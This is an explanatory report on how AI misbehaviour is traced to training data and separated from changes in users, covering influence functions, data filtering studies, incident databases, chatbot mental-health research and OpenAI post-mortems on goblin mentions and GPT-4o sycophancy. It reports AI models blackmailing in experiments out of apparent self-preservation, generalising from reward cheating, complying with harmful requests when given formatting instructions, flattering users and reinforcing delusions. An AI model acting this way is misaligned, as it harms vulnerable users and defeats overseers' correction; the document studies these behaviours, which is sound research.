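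In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support this only indirectly, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and they didn't pre-train a model without the stories about evil AI. The statement also directs attention to the people who wrote about evil AI, although Anthropic chose to train on their writing and designed the safety training that failed to prevent the blackmail.

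Pre-training text can also change what a model learns from a later reward. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat for reward also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character, the wider misbehavior disappeared. An auditor who examined only the reward signal would have seen that it rewarded cheating, but could not have predicted whether the model would also misbehave in other ways.

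## Tracing a behavior to particular training examples

An audit can find training examples that seem likely to encourage flattery, but it can't show that they did. The direct test is to remove those examples, retrain the model from the same checkpoint, and measure whether it flatters users less. Investigators should also do a separate run that removes the same number of randomly chosen examples, because training on less data can change behavior whichever examples are removed. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of its replies. If the rate falls to 20% without 10,000 suspect examples and to 28% without 10,000 random ones, only 8 of the 10 percentage points come from removing those particular examples.

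In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers predicted which of 1,000 training examples would make a model misbehave and deleted 244 of them. This reduced misbehavior in all four models they tried. But in GPT-4.1, deleting 244 random examples reduced it even more, so that model's improvement was not evidence that the researchers had picked the right examples.

Separately testing each example in a dataset of 378,000 would take 378,000 training runs, and random variation between runs would usually hide the effect of a single example. Researchers therefore estimate which examples mattered. If they retrain at all, they do so only to check the estimate.

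### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it in this form:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is the training example, and θ stands for the finished model's weights.
- f(θ) is a number that measures the behavior, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of flattering replies.
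- L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, which is high when the model finds the example's answer improbable.
- ∇ means the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast a quantity changes as that weight rises. The raised T means that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Roughly, it measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

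The terms apply from right to left. The example's gradient is the push it exerts on the weights, H⁻¹ turns that push into a change in the weights, and ∇f turns the change in the weights into a change in behavior.

Suppose a model has only one weight, and that raising it increases the flattery measure at a rate of 2 and lowers the example's loss at a rate of 3. If H is 6, the example's influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. If moving the weight raised the loss on the other examples ten times as much, H would be 60 and the influence would be 0.1. Removing this example from a dataset of N examples should change the flattery measure by about −1/N times its influence.

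For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use rough approximations such as EK-FAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training before then.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations in cases where they knew the right answer. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the model trained with them got right. They then counted how many of the ten examples ranked most influential contained the pattern or fact. In their largest models, the share reached 86% for the pattern that makes "there are few cars" acceptable and "there are all cars" wrong, but no more than 30% for pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. A keyword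 search scored 100% on the pronouns. Many of the highly ranked examples without the pattern or fact were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the researchers warn that mistaken rankings could lead to "unwarranted blame".

A cheaper method leaves out H and compares gradients directly. An example scores highly if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as training on an unwanted reply, q. These directions change as training goes on, so a common version called TracIn adds up the comparison over several checkpoints:

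score(z) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that point.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a simplified method to compare unsafe replies with all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The comparison took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% of examples that most closely matched the unsafe replies and trained several models on the rest. One kind of attack that tricks models into giving harmful answers then succeeded up to 22% less often. The removed examples looked harmless and included coding tasks and arithmetic word problems.

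Two estimates of a training example's influence can disagree even if both are accurate, because they can measure different effects. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that gradient similarity predicts the effect of one extra training step on an example, while an influence function predicts the effect of giving the example more weight and training the model until it converges again. In a model simple enough for both effects to be calculated properly, the two rankings of training examples were nearly unrelated. Neither effect is the same as that of removing the example and retraining.

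Attribution methods also do worse when many documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. When only one document contained a fact, an estimator called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents contained it, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. Another estimator, EK-FAC, fell less sharply, from 70% to 45%. Part of the problem was that these methods average over every word of a document, although only a few words convey the fact. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a different loss, found far more of the right documents.

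Other methods use the model's activations. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for Llama 2. Their method combines activations with gradients, and 99.6% of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 5.6% for an influence function. Planted examples are easy to find, though, because they openly show the behavior they teach.

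### A behavior that filtering reduced

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a report for the AI research company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used activations to trace a behavior that nobody had planted in the open model OLMo 2. After preference training, the model began to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. It refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request.

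Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests of this kind and used them to build a probe, a direction like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's harmful replies. They computed a similar difference for each pair in the preference data, between the activations for the preferred answer and the rejected one. Pairs whose differences point in nearly the same direction as the probe are suspected of causing the harmful behavior.

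In the pairs the probe ranked highest, the user requested explicit or insulting content, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, and repeated the preference training, harmful replies fell by 63%. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by a gradient method or by a language model's toxicity ratings reduced harmful replies less. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the ratings. When they kept the probe's 30,000 pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected labels, harmful replies fell by 78%.

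This is good evidence that the cause was fairly concentrated. It also links the behavior to a decision by OLMo 2's developers, who had GPT-4o grade the answers with a rubric. In these pairs, the grades favored compliance. Dropping every pair with an answer from any of four of the twenty models that wrote them cut harmful replies by 84%, but this probably removed much more data, and each way of ranking the pairs gave a different set of four.

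### When no group of examples stands out

Blank and colleagues applied the same method to OLMo 3, whose sycophancy rose during preference training. Removing up to 60,000 of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A search for conversations in which a user corrected the model's facts found only 11, and the model did not wrongly give in during any of them. Another selection method had worked on a different dataset, but here models trained on the 25,000 pairs it ranked as most sycophantic were less than 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

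The researchers conclude that the cause is diffuse, meaning that a great many examples each contribute a little. They also trained models on random samples from the half of the data that came from the large and small Qwen models:

| Random pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

With 75,000 random pairs, the rate of sycophancy was about as high as after OLMo 3's own preference training on the whole dataset. The samples show that no particular pair was necessary, but they don't prove that the cause was diffuse. If a few thousand harmful pairs were scattered through the data, a larger random sample would contain more of them and so would also produce more sycophancy. The better evidence for a diffuse cause is that two methods of searching for such pairs failed, though a better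 method might still find some.

Filtering has also mostly failed on SFT data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including using bold text, giving both-sides answers and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviors, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible reduced the behavior no more than removing a random 10%. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviors.

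Bad methods probably aren't the explanation, because some of the same methods worked well when researchers planted the cause themselves. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. That rate fell to zero when they had another language model read the examples and removed the worst half, but only to 13.9% when they removed a random half.

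Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these habits before SFT, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat training would bring out. If so, the cause lies mainly in earlier data, and filtering the SFT data would not find it. Their experiment was small, and their fine-tuned model often failed to give usable answers. A reader of their post repeated one of their measurements on the model before fine-tuning and got 69% instead of 29%.

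A ranking can help change a behavior without explaining what caused it. Luo and colleagues ranked SFT examples by their influence on whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. Deleting the highest- or lowest-ranked 2.5%, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples had a large effect, much larger than rewriting answers in random examples. So a company that fixes a behavior by editing certain examples hasn't shown that the original versions caused it.

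### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is an answer that the model writes. Nautiyal (2026) released BehaviorTrace in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* as a set of tests for methods that look for the rollouts that caused a behavior. Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the link. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a bonus reward for containing "QZXBT". The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause, so a good method should rank them at the top.

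The table gives the share of top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus in three runs with identical settings:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |

The targeted methods compared each rollout's gradient with the gradient for producing QZXBT. They scored more than four times chance, which looks impressive. But a control that ranked rollouts only by the size of their gradients, with no information about QZXBT, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. The reason lies in how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards:

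1. The model writes a group of four answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation.
2. If all four answers earn the same reward, every result is zero and the group doesn't change the model.
3. If one answer earns 8 and the others earn nothing, the results are 1.5 for that answer and −0.5 for each of the others. A reward of 1 instead of 8 would give the same numbers, so every group with unequal rewards pushes the model about equally hard.
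4. The size of the gradient at each step therefore depends largely on how many groups had unequal rewards.
5. The planted bonus made rewards unequal, because only some answers in a group received it. Steps with large gradients thus tended to be the steps with bonuses, and anyone who ranked by size would find them.

In this analysis, all rollouts from the same step also shared one gradient, so no method could distinguish the rollouts that had received the bonus from the others. When Nautiyal compared only rollouts from early steps that had changed the model, every method scored within about 3 points of chance. The methods had identified when the model learned something, but not which answers led it to write QZXBT.

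Computing a separate gradient for each answer gave inconclusive results. They differed between runs, and in one case a new batch of answers from the same checkpoint reversed the conclusion about a method.

Retraining gave a much clearer result. Nautiyal had tried it in an earlier, closely matched set-up, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the model's use of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random made no difference in any run. The test had only 20 prompts, so these are drops of 7, 3 and 6 replies. In the first run, the model still wrote QZXBT for about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because the supervised examples had already taught it the link.

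### Ranked lists as evidence

Investigators should treat a list of training examples ranked by estimated influence as a hypothesis until retraining confirms it. Suppose an expert tells a court that the 100 examples with the most influence on a company's model all contain flattery. The court should ask what happened when someone removed them and retrained the model, whether removing 100 random examples had the same effect, and how much the results varied between runs. Without these tests, the list may reflect only large gradients or shared words.

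Usually only the developer can run the test, because it requires the data, the starting checkpoint and a lot of computing power. An independent expert could still choose which examples to remove and leave the training to the developer. Repeating preference training takes far less computing power than repeating pre-training, so a dispute over preference data should be much easier to settle than one over web text.

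A negative result can also mislead. If 50 documents teach a model the same behavior, removing any one of them will probably change nothing. A company could then truthfully say of each document that the model would have behaved the same way without it, even though the 50 together caused the behavior.

A behavior with a diffuse cause can't be traced to a single document, and often not to a single decision either. In OLMo 3, no preference pair looked responsible for the sycophancy, but swapping the labels on all the pairs from the two Qwen models showed that the choice of those models had mattered. Investigators who find nothing in individual examples should therefore test larger units, such as all the answers from one model or all the judgments made with one rubric. Even that might not explain a habit like telling users that their feelings are valid. If Rosser and Lee are right about where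 most such habits come from, it would be hard to trace them to any decision more specific than the decision to train an assistant.

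## Separating the model's behavior from its users

Retraining experiments use the same test prompts before and after retraining, so a change in users can't explain their results. Outside the laboratory, evidence of harm is usually a count of bad conversations from company logs, complaints or lawsuits. That count rises if the model gets worse, but also if more people use it or start bringing it harder problems.

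Suppose a model errs in 5% of emotional-support chats and 0.5% of all other chats. If 10% of its chats are for support, its overall error rate is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%. If support grows to 30% of chats, the overall rate almost doubles to 1.85%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Standardization removes this effect by applying every model's error rates to the same user mix. Suppose the company then releases a new model that errs less often in both kinds of chat:

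| | Support chats | Other chats | Overall, 10% support | Overall, 30% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 0.5% | 0.95% | 1.85% |
| New model | 4% | 0.4% | 0.76% | 1.48% |

If support chats grew from 10% to 30% of the total around the time of the release, the overall rate in the logs would rise from 0.95% to 1.48%, and a reporter could easily conclude that the new model was worse. A fair comparison takes both figures from the same column.

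When a new model is better for some people and worse for others, the assumed share of support chats can decide which model has the lower total error rate. A new model with error rates of 3% in support chats and 0.8% in other chats would do worse than the old one if 10% of chats were support chats (1.02% against 0.95%), but better if 30% were (1.46% against 1.85%). Companies should therefore publish the rate for each group as well as the total. The groups also need to be fairly narrow, because if support chats shift from exam nerves to suicidal thoughts, the error rate within them may rise without any change in the model.

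### How incidents reach the record

Public incident databases can't supply these rates, because nobody knows how many harmless conversations took place for each harmful one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions.

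Biases at these filters multiply. In a hypothetical case where a dramatic harm passes each of the six filters 80% of the time and a quiet one 50% of the time, the database would contain 26% of the dramatic harms and 1.6% of the quiet ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone would report. The same is probably true of sycophancy, since people may never notice that a chatbot has flattered them into a bad decision.

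Comparisons between companies are also difficult. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, but cautions that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The number of reports collected can also depend on how much time one volunteer has. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database who stopped looking for further reports on an incident when time ran out.

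Lawsuits are an even more selective sample, because somebody must have suffered a serious injury, obtained the chat logs and found a lawyer willing to take the case. They can reveal a whole conversation in detail, but they are very poor evidence of how often such conversations happen.

### When the product changes its users

Standardization shows what would have happened if the users had stayed the same, which is the wrong comparison if the model changed them. Suppose the company in the example had made its old model warmer, and this caused support chats to grow from 10% to 30% of all chats. A standardized comparison would show no effect because the error rates within each kind of chat stayed the same, even though the update caused the entire rise from 0.95% to 1.85%.

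The company could detect this by giving the warmer model to a random half of its users and comparing the overall rates, including any difference in how many support chats each half starts. This test would still miss people who sign up later because they heard the model is good company.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a model can change what people want from it. They steered an open Llama model toward or away from relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, simulating emotion and showing interest in getting to know the user. They randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

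At the end of the month, people with relationship-seeking versions were more interested in future AI companionship than people with relationship-avoiding ones, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their initial advantage in how engaging people found them. Participants got their version at random, so their personalities can't explain the extra interest in companionship. In a separate group that talked to a model only once, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

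An effect of 5.8 points is modest, and people who intend to seek companionship may not act on that intention. But the effect means that a developer can't assume outside factors alone determine its mix of users. Kirk and colleagues also estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already mildly relationship-seeking, and that the effects peak at a moderate level of relationship-seeking.

### Profiles and memory

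A product can also carry a user's traits from one conversation into the next. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile matching the user before each question, all 14 models became more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on whose profile it was. The average increase fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when a long conversation about science and coding came between the profile and the question.

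The same experiment shows how much the user mix can matter even without any profile. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed very open to it. A service with more stubborn users would therefore look more sycophantic. Rates varied even more between models, from 0.18% to 47.88%. The people and messages were all synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are and can't be read as rates for real users.

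In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from Reddit in which the forum had faulted the writer. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

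| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation history it came from. The students had contributed the same conversations in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers had processed them, and user selection is unlikely to explain it. In a commercial product, the developer would design this processing step.

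It is less clear which part of the processing was responsible. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction to personalize that accompanied each profile, but *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with plain chat history and found that extracting memories substantially increased sycophancy. Pairing the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help settle the question. Llama 4 Scout's result is also hard to attribute to the students, because unrelated synthetic conversations raised its sycophancy by 15 points.

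### Do chatbots harm vulnerable people or attract them?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and because these cases are so rare, false alarms could make up much of the total.

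These estimates describe ChatGPT's mix of users but don't establish cause and effect. People in crisis may turn to ChatGPT, ChatGPT may deepen the crisis, or people in crisis may use it about as much as everyone else. Distinguishing these possibilities would require following the same people over time or comparing users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

OpenAI's announcement is more informative about the model. The company tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. A different mix of users can't explain that improvement. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations fell by 65% in real use, but it didn't publish the before and after rates, which outsiders would need for standardization.

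Surveys taken at a single point in time also do not show the direction of causation. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI use could have led to depression, depression could have led to AI use, or something else, such as losing a job, could have led to both.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomized whether people typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They didn't randomize how long people used the chatbot beyond a required five minutes a day. Participants who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and spent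 less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

That result is compatible with causation in either direction, since people who were becoming lonelier might have chosen to talk for longer. Participants overall became slightly less lonely, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. The comparison between voice and text adjusts for time spent, but the voice versions made people talk longer, so the adjustment loses some of the benefit of randomization.

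Trials that compare chatbot users with people not given a chatbot are better evidence about harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. There was no overall difference in loneliness between the groups. In another three-week trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depressive symptoms fell more among ChatGPT users than among people who received nothing. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health after a month. These results count against the idea that a few weeks of ordinary use harms the average person.

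Trial averages provide very little information about people in crisis. If the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had resembled ChatGPT's weekly users, fewer than one of the 981 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania. A chatbot could badly harm such people without visibly changing the average.

Longer studies suggest that vulnerable people choose to use chatbots more, but the findings on harm are less consistent. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used social chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, heavier use did predict more loneliness. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. A study of Chinese adolescents, described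 in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for *Living with AI Companions*, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. Lower in-person contact accounted for most of the link between sustained use and well-being, which could mean that the chatbot took time away from friends. But the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people who had lost friends for other reasons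 might have turned to the chatbot for company.

The clearest evidence that users and chatbots influence each other comes from the worst cases. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of whom had developed delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

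The order of messages makes it less plausible that the chatbots merely echoed their users, but it can't rule out an outside cause, such as an illness that was getting worse anyway. Most of the logs came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study can't show how often such spirals happen or how many similar users avoid them.

### Borrowing a design from YouTube

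Another problem with logs is that users often ask for the responses that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting people's moral judgments, for example by calling a partner "toxic". Users had nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions like "am I wrong". Researchers can't tell from the logs how Claude would have replied if the same people had asked more neutral questions.

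Research on recommender systems faces a similar problem. Someone who watches a lot of extreme videos on YouTube may be following the site's recommendations or their own taste. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built automated accounts from the viewing histories of 125 real people:

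1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch that person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three ignored the history and followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar.
4. The researchers scored how partisan each bot's videos were and subtracted: preference = experience − algorithm.

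*Experience* is the score for the person's own choices, and *algorithm* is the score for a bot that only followed recommendations. A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have recommended. The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommendations would have led those heavy viewers toward more moderate material.

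This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pushing such viewers further right, at least in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about where their preferences came from, because the real viewers had been seeing recommendations all along, and those may have shaped the preferences that the formula measures. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019, and nobody can rerun the old version.

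Researchers could adapt the design by replaying the first part of a real conversation to several chat models, then sending each model either the user's actual next message or a neutral one. Differences between models given the same message would come from the models, and differences between one model's two replies would come from the user's wording. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they gave the students' histories to five models.

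The adaptation only works well for one reply at a time. A viewer can play the next video in their history regardless of what YouTube recommends, but a user's next message responds to what the chatbot has just written and may make no sense after a different reply. A second model could play the user, but the results would depend on how realistically it played the part. Testing single replies avoids this problem but would miss most of the slow accumulation that Mehta and colleagues found.

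### When the user mix becomes part of the design

A developer can fairly say that it didn't make its users lonely or ill, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, whatever its design. But the developer can predict this without measuring anything, so it should test its model on the conversations these users are likely to have. Releasing the model unchanged after measuring how often it fails them counts as developer intent in the weaker sense.

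A product can attract vulnerable people, which goes further than its developer foreseeing that they will use it. Character.AI's users can talk to characters that play romantic partners or therapists, so the product predictably attracts many people seeking comfort. Standardizing its error rate to the user mix of a general assistant would show engineers whether its replies are worse in comparable chats. But the standardized rate would exclude any harm that arises because the product attracts people who are easier to hurt.

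A practical test is whether the company could have chosen another design that would have led to a different mix of users. If a randomized trial shows that a warmer voice or a memory feature increases emotional-support chats, the increase results from the company's decision as well as from the users.

But judging companies by how many vulnerable people they attract would give them a reason to turn such people away. A small trial in which ChatGPT users became less depressed suggests that some of those people would lose real help. A company with ten times as many suicidal users as its rival may have built a more dangerous product, or one that people in trouble find more useful. To find out which, investigators would have to compare how those users fare with how they would have fared without the product.

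## Company investigations that combined several methods

Outside researchers usually have one kind of evidence about a commercial model, such as some volunteers' chat logs or the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. The developer also has the model's traffic, reward signals, training data and unreleased checkpoints, and can check one against another. Developers sometimes publish the results in a post-mortem, an account of why a model misbehaved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete example, though it concerns ChatGPT's harmless habit of filling its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

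### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked them to count it too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but the increase could also have come from users asking more about fantasy games. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming and did not investigate further at the time.

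The creatures multiplied again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That option added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rates:

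- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

Goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI concluded that the habit was not simply a broad internet trend, which would have spread more evenly. But the ratio doesn't show whether the prompt, the training behind the personality or its users caused the difference. People who choose a nerdy assistant may well talk about goblins more than other people.

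OpenAI then audited its rewards by comparing answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between users can't explain this result, because the answers compared were to the same task. The result supports a training artifact, since OpenAI wanted playfulness and says it didn't know it was rewarding mentions of the creatures.

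OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward had no bias and the datasets were independent, it would favor answers with creature words in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about once in 75 audits. It is less clear whether the reward favored the creature words themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answers again.

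OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. That is likely, though another reward in the same training run could have raised both rates. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether that reward was responsible, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

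In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This was in effect an ablation on live traffic, because it removed the personality's prompt while the people who had chosen Nerdy presumably kept using ChatGPT with the same interests. If those interests had been the main cause, goblin mentions should have stayed as frequent. The fall is therefore evidence that the prompt was a trigger and that the user mix was not the main cause.

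GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Neither the Nerdy prompt nor the users who selected it can therefore explain the increase. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers then became SFT examples. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have received the faulty reward. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the SFT data from that of the reward.

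Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The goblins that remained after release were still a training artifact, but OpenAI had knowingly accepted them, which is developer intent in the weaker sense. This hardly matters for goblins, but it would matter a great deal if the model had been encouraging self-harm.

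### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to Georgetown Law, one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt because of the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

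OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective" and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem published on May 2, OpenAI said it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

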